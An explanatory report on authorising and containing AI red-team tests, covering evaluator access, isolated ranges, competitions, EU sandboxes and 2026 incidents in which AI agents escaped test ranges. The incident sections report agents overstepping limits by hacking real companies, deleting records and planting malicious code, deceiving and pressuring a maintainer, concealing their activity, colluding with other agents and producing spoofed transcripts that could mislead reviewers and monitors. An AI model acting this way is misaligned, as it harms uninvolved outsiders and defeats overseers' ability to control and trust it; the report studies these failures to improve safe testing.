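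None of this stops a developer from favouring friendly evaluators. Published criteria would help, because rejected applicants could show that they had met them. Anthropic's list of evidence for penetration testing firms is a good example, but it doesn't seem to have a similar list for people who want to evaluate its models. Independent accreditation would help more, because the developer could accept anyone with the credential, but Kalkar and colleagues found that nobody yet accredits AI evaluators.

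Developers could also state in every published evaluation what access the evaluator had and for how long. A reader who learns that an evaluator had only black-box access, for just five days, would know not to put much weight on a finding that the model is safe. This would take developers almost no effort and make it harder to present a brief test as a thorough one.

US Representative Josh Gottheimer wants confidentiality terms to leave members of access programmes free to share serious vulnerabilities and misuse risks, including with government agencies. In his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, he urged OpenAI to follow Anthropic's approach. This freedom matters most to people who discover a danger that the developer would prefer to keep quiet.

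Anthropic also offers some of the benefits without vetting every user. It argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is much lower if people receive only a specific output, such as a suggested patch, and can't prompt the model directly. Its business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code on those terms, so the hospital could have its booking software checked without joining the verification programme. An evaluator would gain little from this, because testing a model means asking it questions that its developer did not choose.

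## What makes a testing environment safe and authorised?

A tester with permission and deep access can still do harm if the test runs in the wrong place. The test environment is the set of computers, networks and accounts that a test must stay within. When a person types messages to a chatbot, the environment might be one web page on a test server. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code needs firmer limits, because it may try routes that nobody planned.

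Testers use three main kinds of environment. An isolated range is a simulated network where a model can attempt dangerous tasks, such as hacking, without touching real systems. A competition platform lets members of the public attack models for prizes. In a regulatory sandbox, an authority supervises a firm while it develops or tests a new system.

| | Isolated range | Competition platform | Regulatory sandbox |
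|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the test | Senior staff at the testing organisation, plus the developer if the model is unreleased or has its safeguards off | The organiser, together with the companies that supply the models | A public authority |
| Who may enter | Vetted staff and contractors | Anyone who registers and accepts the rules; private contests are by invitation | Firms that develop AI systems, sometimes with their customers |
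| What they may test | Dangerous capabilities, against simulated targets | Whether a model withstands the attacks that the contest describes | Whether a new system works safely and meets the law |

The word "sandbox" has two meanings, which are sometimes confused. Engineers use it to mean an isolated computing environment, like those inside a range. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement, and the system in it may be serving real customers.

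### How much isolation does a test need?

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains how the UK institute contains AI agents. The model runs outside the sandbox. When the model outputs a request to run code, a program called Inspect runs the code inside the sandbox, where the code can reach only what the sandbox's settings allow.

AISI considers three aspects of isolation separately. Limits on tooling determine which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops it from breaking into the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls its access to the internet and other outside systems. A model that only answers questions about hacking may need no tools, whereas an agent attacking a simulated company needs strong host and network isolation.

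AISI's sandboxing toolkit offers lightweight containers for simpler tests and virtual machines, which imitate whole computers, for risky ones. A senior person responsible for the evaluation chooses between them with a technical lead, case by case. AISI has also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research, which are also leading evaluators, to adopt its sandboxes.

Case-by-case decisions can go out of date as models improve. AISI used to routinely allow internet access in its hacking tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) concedes that AISI did not revisit that judgement quickly enough, and staff must now justify internet access each time.

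### Rules for running an isolated range

Anthropic has published some of the most specific rules. In August 2026, after agents in outside tests had reached real systems, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. These practices apply when a partner runs hacking tests with its own software, and Anthropic follows them too.

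The range should have no internet access by default. Its only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. The API keys should stay outside the range. Someone must verify these settings before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt an agent that leaves its scope.

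The evaluator then checks the range itself by having the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it gets out. This test runs under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable, because an agent whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish.

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the claim is false, and a model that finds a connection may conclude that the websites it sees are part of the simulation. An instruction applies whether or not the connection is supposed to be there.

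An AISI experiment suggests that such instructions help a great deal. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's model attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt prohibited internet access. But evaluators may run a test thousands of times, and at the lower rate they should expect about four breaches per thousand runs.

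A written scope cannot replace technical barriers. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also advises giving agents few permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

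Anthropic expects continuous monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. The monitor, which may be an AI model, needs a copy of the scope so that it can recognise a breach. If it detects one, it should alert a person and end the run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has also introduced live monitoring, and that it resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

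Someone must also have the authority to stop a test. According to DIGIT, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends naming the people responsible for an agent's activity in higher-risk uses. The Australian guidance adds that organisations should rehearse an emergency shutdown, since an untested procedure may not work.

That person needs to be reachable. Socket reports that in a set of AISI's runs selected as likely to produce breaches, the model tried to ask permission 81% of the time. It went ahead 27% of the time despite receiving only automated messages. An agent running overnight could ask a sensible question, get an automated reply and carry on.

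### What contractors must agree to

A developer that hires an outside firm to run the range has to put these duties into the agreement. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it would review its terms for outside testers, covering how the two sides agree on scope, who decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what OpenAI expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping. It also planned to set clearer rules for reporting incidents, which matter because a developer can't warn the owner of a damaged website until its contractor reports the damage.

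None of this guidance appears to be legally binding in itself. Formal guidance will replace the NCSC's interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, though it hopes shared practice will later inform formal standards. For now, an evaluator's main reason to comply is that the developer can withhold its next model. Anthropic has not explained how it checks that its partners keep their commitments.

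### Realism and containment

Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but can make it less informative. AISI had allowed access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. Without it, an agent may fail only because it lacks a common program, and the developer might then release a model that is more dangerous than it appeared in the test.

Evaluators can put copies of useful tools inside the range, but AISI points out that it is hard to predict which ones an agent will need. They can also open only part of the network. AISI is building finer controls that might, for example, let an agent download software from an approved list but not post anything on a public website.

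A very realistic simulation brings a different risk, because the model may find it harder to tell the invented systems from real ones. Clear instructions and a test range with no route to the real systems both reduce that risk.

When realism and containment conflict in a hacking test, evaluators should usually choose containment. They can report that the lack of internet access may have limited the model's performance, and readers can allow for it. But the people whose computers an agent might attack never agreed to take part in the test. DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers an isolated and disconnected environment the most robust choice for the riskiest activities.

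### A scope statement for the hospital's chatbot

The researcher testing the hospital's booking chatbot needs a much simpler environment. A test copy with invented patient records and no connection to the real appointment system would be enough. The scope statement could read as follows.

A hospital might, for example, authorise a test of whether one patient can make its chatbot reveal or change another patient's booking. The hospital authorises tests of its own instructions, accounts and test booking system, and the model's developer authorises attempts to bypass the model's safeguards in a separate letter. Testers must have both documents before they start. The test runs from 8 to 19 March 2027, from 9 am to 5 pm, and covers only the test copy of the chatbot. An attached record gives the model version and the chatbot's instructions, tools and memory settings. Testers may type messages by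 hand from the three test accounts, in up to 400 conversations. They must not use the live chatbot, contact patients, run automated tools, log in with any password the chatbot reveals, or test the systems of the cloud host or the booking software's supplier. The chatbot has a flaw if it shows or changes any detail of a booking that does not belong to the logged-in patient. Each day before testing begins, a hospital engineer confirms that the test copy can connect only to the model's API. If a real patient's record appears or the chatbot reaches a live system, testers must stop and telephone the hospital's security lead, and they must not copy the record. If they manage to cancel an invented patient's booking, they must not repeat it. The security lead or the named deputy can stop the test at any time without giving a reason, and one of them is on call throughout. Testers must report each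 flaw to the hospital and the developer within one working day, with the number of attempts it took, and may publish after 90 days, without passwords or personal data.

The hospital should fill in the names and telephone numbers before anyone signs. It also has to check that its cloud host permits the test. If the researcher later wants an AI agent to send the messages, the hospital would need to write a new statement, put the prohibitions into the agent's prompt and add live monitoring. It should also block the agent's access to everything outside the test copy, since the agent might not follow the prompt.

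### Competition platforms

Testers in a competition avoid most of this negotiation because the organiser supplies both the target and the permission. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people each had 50 minutes on a laptop provided by the organisers to attack models from several companies. Contests have since moved online and now often involve AI agents as well as chatbots.

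Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, relaunched its Arena on 20 October 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the opening competition, which offered $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Entrants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as a web page. New scenarios were due each week until 2 November.

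The public Arena offers only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes using models without safeguards, and admits only vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. In both cases the agents work in simulated environments. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the company and outside testers try to escape from these environments before a contest, and that the company watches for signs of a breakout during it.

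A human entrant has to direct each AI agent under test. If anyone ignores a misbehaving agent, Gray Swan bars them from that competition and later ones.

The Arena has general rules and rules specific to each contest. In a June 2025 version, Gray Swan allowed each person to register only once and required entrants to follow the rules of the particular challenge. For a small contest that year, Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* counted taking part as accepting both the contest rules and the company's terms of service. Gray Swan could change the rules or prizes until the contest opened, and kept the right to interpret the rules "in the spirit of a fair competition".

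Other organisers keep more control. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, reserves the right to replace judges and change the judging criteria for its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge* at any time without notice, and its decision is final. Someone who spends weeks on an attack could therefore lose a prize because of criteria that did not exist when the challenge began.

The judges may also come from outside the company. Gray Swan (2025) announced in April that the US government's AI institute would join its British counterpart in judging a contest on AI agents. Outside judges make the judging more credible, but they don't extend what the contest permits. An entrant who finds a successful attack in the Arena still needs the developer's authorisation to try it on the developer's ordinary product.

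Competitions can give people without the right employer a way into testing. The most successful entrant in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The Arena's online community grew to about 15,000 people, although Fredrikson said that attacking agents now takes more technical skill and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Gray Swan invites top performers to join its paid client work. A record of results is arguably better evidence of skill than an employer's name, but it is little evidence of whether someone can keep information confidential.

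### Regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

Competitions and isolated ranges help people find out what a model can do, while a regulatory sandbox is mainly for a firm that wants to develop a product and get an authority's guidance on the law. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a sandbox as a supervised space for testing an innovation in real-world conditions before it goes on the market.

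The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, applicants are providers (roughly, those who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name) and firms that plan to become providers. They can apply with a customer, so a hospital could take part alongside its chatbot supplier.

The firm and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, conditions, methods and timetable. The authority supervises the work and advises on how to comply. If it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that the firm cannot effectively reduce, it can suspend the test or end the firm's participation.

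A firm that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the AI Act. It is safe from fines under another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority for that law also took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The firm remains liable for harm to others, so if the chatbot told a patient in the trial to double a dose, the patient could still sue even if the supplier escaped a fine.

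The Act also lets some sandbox projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The project must serve a substantial public interest, such as better healthcare, and the firm must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough. The firm must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete it afterwards.

These protections apply to the firm developing the system. An independent researcher can't use a sandbox to attack another company's product without that company's consent, and an authority's approval of the plan does not permit anyone to break into a third party's computers.

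### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

Firms may also test certain high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox. Suppose the hospital's supplier wants the chatbot to help decide which emergency patients a nurse should see first. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, along with others such as recruitment and credit scoring.

Under the 2024 text, the supplier sends a test plan to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules on AI products. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit answer. The supplier must also register the test, which can last up to six months. The supplier can extend it once, by up to six more months, if it notifies the authority and explains why.

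Participants must give informed consent after learning what the test is for, how long it will last and what rights they have. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the supplier to delete their data. The Act makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

Consent would be difficult in an emergency department, where a patient in severe pain may not take in an explanation. The Act therefore also requires that qualified people oversee the test and that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. A nurse would have to be able to overrule the chatbot's ranking before a wrongly ranked patient came to harm.

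The authority can demand information and make unannounced inspections. The supplier must report serious incidents and suspend the test if it can't fix the problem immediately. The supplier is liable for damage, as it would be in a sandbox, but the provisions on outside testing don't include the sandbox's protection from fines. A cautious supplier might therefore prefer a sandbox, if its country has one.

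### Which sandboxes are open?

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, gave them another year, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new deadline of 2 August 2027.

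Few countries would have met the first deadline comfortably. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites a count by the European Parliament's researchers in which only Spain had a working sandbox in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Other sandboxes may have opened since, so a firm should ask its national authority before relying on these figures.

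According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendment also lets the EU's AI Office run an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for small firms, start-ups and small mid-caps (somewhat larger companies). The sandbox may not help anyone soon, since CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written when the law was still a proposal, gave 2028 as the sandbox's start year.

Firms may find the expanded rules on testing outside sandboxes more immediately useful. ACT, a trade body that lobbied for parts of the amendment, welcomes the expansion in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) and mentions recruitment, education and credit scoring. The 2024 text already covered those uses, so the change probably matters more for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

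On 4 December 2026, member states also agreed on common principles for all regulatory sandboxes, not just those for AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that sandboxes may include temporary exemptions from some legal requirements, and that governments should keep paperwork low under the principles. The principles are a recommendation, so they do not oblige a country to open its AI sandbox earlier. If a country waits until the last permitted day, its firms will have only four months to use the sandbox before the Act's duties for recruitment, credit-scoring and similar systems begin on 2 December 2027.

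## What happened when authorised tests reached real systems in 2026?

Many of the rules for isolated ranges date from the summer of 2026, after AI agents in several hacking tests attacked people and companies outside the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute AISI each disclosed such a case between 21 July and 4 August. In each case the testers had permission to use the model and attack a simulated target, but the outsiders had not given permission and did not know a test was under way.

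OpenAI was the first to disclose that models under test had bypassed their isolation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records.

### Anthropic's open range

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. All three began in test environments supplied by Irregular, a contractor that builds hacking tests.

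Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the text. But the environment had internet access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither had noticed.

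The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude failed to reach the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

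In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real computers installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that computer to get further into the company's systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise.

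Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and halted all its hacking tests the same day. It had identified the three incidents by the next day, and it notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, but the two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third.

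Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent to find suspicious transcripts quickly, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. When it published these results on 9 September, it had found four incidents in seven runs in total.

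All four incidents happened in tests built by the same contractor, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem with the supply chain for evaluations. The outlet mentions that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a test.

### The UK institute's deliberate choice

AISI deliberately left its range open to the internet for realism. While comparing a new range with an existing one, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

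In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

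The agents began acting out of bounds on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, the team had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Before publishing its account on 4 August, AISI notified GitHub, where the agent had submitted its code. AISI and GitHub worked together to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users Mythos 5 had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

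Anthropic had identified Mythos 5's attack on real systems by Friday 24 July, and AISI's agents started attacking outsiders the next day, mostly using the same model. Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's August report mentions a warning from one to the other, though Anthropic may have given one privately. If it didn't, a call that Friday might have persuaded AISI to close the connection before the weekend.

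### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) and AISI's figure of 10 out of 122 (about 1 in 12) measure different things. The nearly 2,000-fold difference between them therefore doesn't show how dangerous AISI's testing was compared with Anthropic's.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems. AISI counted every action outside the limits of the test, including failed attempts, and its agents' most serious attempts failed. So some of AISI's 10 runs might not have met Anthropic's definition.

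The totals also cover different kinds of runs. Anthropic's includes every run in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and most of those agents presumably had a task they could solve without going online. AISI's comes from a single difficult challenge with internet access in every run, and about a third of the runs used the model that caused most of the trouble. It would be fairer to compare AISI's rate with the rate for the exercises that went wrong at Anthropic, but Anthropic's July report doesn't give the number of runs for each.

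The runs were also not independent of each other. Four of Anthropic's six repeated one exercise and hit the same company. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single early breach could therefore lead to several more.

Neither figure is a good guide to how often a released model would do such things, because both organisations had removed safeguards that customers' versions have and had told the models to hack something.

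### Which rule failed?

| | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The prompt did not list the permitted targets | The prompt did not tell agents to leave real people alone |
| Configuration | The internet was open by mistake | The internet was open on purpose, but in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits |
| Monitoring | No live monitoring; discovery took up to seven months | General security monitoring raised the alarm after about three days |
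| Risk judgement | A range with only fictional targets seemed low-risk | AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and did not revisit it soon enough |

The configuration mistake mattered most at Anthropic. A simple check of the connection before the first run would probably have revealed it. Each company seems to have relied on the other to know how the range was set up, a common problem when one organisation writes the prompt and another supplies the machines.

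At AISI, the main failure was an outdated risk judgement. The range's network connection matched the settings the institute had approved, so an inspector checking it against those settings would have found nothing wrong. Someone needed to ask whether the approval still made sense for a model as capable as Mythos 5. Authorisation for this kind of test should therefore expire when the model changes, even if the range stays the same.

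Both organisations also gave the agent an incomplete scope. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In AISI's later experiment with GPT-6 Astra, a ban on internet access nearly eliminated attacks on outsiders, which supports that view. AISI had assumed that a model with ordinary safety training wouldn't need to be told not to deceive strangers.

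Faulty tasks may partly explain why agents went out of bounds. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more extreme solutions, and two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when Claude could not reach its intended target. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Monitoring would not have prevented the agent's first wrong step, but it could have shortened the attack that followed. Anthropic's runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching the traffic would have had hours to notice that the agent was attacking an uninvolved third party.

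### Who answers to the outsiders?

Irregular could permit Claude to attack the machines in its own test range, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic could permit an attack on a real company that shared a name with one Irregular had made up. That company keeps its rights because it never signed a contract with them, even though a contract between Irregular and Anthropic may settle which of them pays for a mistake.

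Criminal law is hard to apply to these events. A model can't be a defendant, and the computer-misuse offences in the United States and the United Kingdom require intent or knowledge, which staff who believed that a range was sealed probably lacked. AISI's staff opened the connection deliberately, but they did so to let agents download tools. A tester who saw an agent attacking a third party and let it continue would be in a much weaker position.

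The need to prove intent would also make it harder to win a civil claim under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An outsider might do better by suing the developer, the contractor or both for negligence, for failing to take reasonable care. But courts in both countries often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a company that had to pay to investigate and replace passwords might recover nothing.

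Such a claim also depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, advised clients that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". An organisation that mistakenly leaves a test range connected to outside systems in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent using the connection.

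Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to organise repairs, but not an admission of legal liability.

The victim can also have legal duties. If the database that Opus 4.7 entered held personal data covered by EU law, the company, which had never heard of the test, would generally have had to report the breach to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk.

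Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's August report mentions an investigation by the police or a regulator, but there may still be one, since authorities may investigate for months before saying anything in public. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. On 4 August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary testing framework, which does not assign responsibility for the earlier breaches.

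Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for computing resources worth $100 million to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study. Few victims could get such a meeting, and a volunteer who maintains a small software project has much less bargaining power. This is one reason to settle compensation in the rules before a test begins.

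### Outside reviews and new rules

All three organisations asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, for an outside review. OpenAI had told Fortune (2026) in July that its own review would involve external advisers and be overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. METR then spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and published its findings on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

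METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. Spoofed transcripts could mislead any review of this kind, including those by Anthropic and AISI, which also searched mainly through transcripts to find out what their agents had done. Records the agents could not access, such as network logs, would be a useful check.

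METR got more generous terms from Anthropic. Its agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR. Extending the review requires both sides to agree, although Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. METR still depends on developers' goodwill for access to information about the next incident, even when it takes no money from them.

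AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR in October. It is unclear whether METR has finished either review, or whether Irregular has published the results of the investigation it was conducting in July.

Anthropic is setting stricter terms for outside testers, as OpenAI also plans to do. It has also added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, to see whether a model gives up or looks for one elsewhere. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never combined such an exercise with a mixture of real and simulated clues.

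AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had set up its new controls on internet access and monitoring, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It now also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Anthropic and AISI agreed on how to examine the evidence together. A few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed.

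### Operational failure or the models' own conduct?

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. In its view, Claude attacked real companies because Anthropic had wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic was also reassured by its newest model, the one that stopped by itself.

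By September it had revised that judgement, conceding that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote in its reasoning. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence each time. As the signs of a real target grew clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its restraint in the actual incident may have been luck.

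Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, because the names matched and the range could reach it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A written scope might have been enough to stop this model.

Anthropic now faults its models for interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing and for pursuing a task despite the risk of harm. It maintains that neither is a new kind of fault, and that no model in the four incidents was pursuing a goal of its own.

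AISI's researchers reached a similar view of their case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They reconstructed the attack on the software project in a simulation and edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

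Misleading information from the testers can't easily explain that result. The problem also extends beyond Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked when they had said an attack would cause real harm. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic's own analysis of the AISI case found severe overreach and dishonesty by Mythos 5.

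A weakness of the experiments is that they took place in simulations. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly describing the environment as simulated, so they might behave better when a real company is involved. But Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its environment as a simulation.

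Where AISI's instruction not to attack appeared may also have mattered. Testers would normally put such a rule in the prompt, but the researchers put it in a summary of earlier work, alongside notes that contradicted it. The 3 in 25 figure therefore probably overstates how often Mythos 5 would ignore a clear prohibition given at the start.

Anthropic and AISI now largely agree that both kinds of failure contributed. Anthropic still believes none of its incidents would have happened if the ranges had been sealed as intended. AISI (2026) likewise wrote in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That seems the right priority for anyone authorising a test. Evaluators run these tests partly to learn how a model will behave, so outsiders' safety can't depend on the model behaving well.

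The models' conduct still affects which precautions work. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the model's claim that the targets were simulated. Anthropic also used Claude for the second stage of its search of 481 million transcripts, so the search could have missed similar cases, although it found the four known incidents again. Evaluators can reduce this risk by comparing an agent's network traffic with the written list of permitted targets, whatever reasons the agent gives.

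## Which rules require developers to test, and to let others test?

METR examined the summer's incidents because the organisations involved asked it to. No law appears to have required OpenAI or Anthropic to allow an outside examination. A legislature that doesn't want to rely on goodwill can impose four different duties on a developer: to test its model, to keep records of the tests, to publish the results, and to let outsiders examine the model or the company.

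Most laws impose only some of these duties. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to conduct and document adversarial testing, and a voluntary EU code also calls for outside evaluators. American state laws mainly require developers to publish information. Only Illinois will require an outside auditor, who will check the company's compliance but need not test the model.

In the table, a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

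| Rule | Applies to | From | Test | Record | Publish | Admit outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Yes, including adversarial testing | Yes | No | Only the EU's AI Office and experts it appoints |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign its safety chapter | Published July 2025 | Yes, in more detail | Yes, for at least ten years | Summaries, where needed | Yes, with two exceptions |
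| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the system's provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Yes | Yes | Test levels, in the instructions for use | Only for some systems |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | As the developer's own framework promises | Originals of redacted documents, for five years | Yes | No, but must disclose evaluators' role |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Yes | As in California |
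| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | As in California | Also the full audit report | Yes, including the audit | Yes, a yearly auditor |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Frontier developers | 1 October 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| US federal framework | Companies that choose to take part | August 2026 | Hacking ability only | Unclear | Unclear | By agreement |

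### The EU's duty of adversarial testing

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that a fault or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

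The article doesn't set a number of attacks or a minimum testing time, and a developer can use its own staff. The developer must describe any internal or external adversarial testing in technical documents that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts and demand access for them. The Act doesn't give a university lab the right to access the same model for testing.

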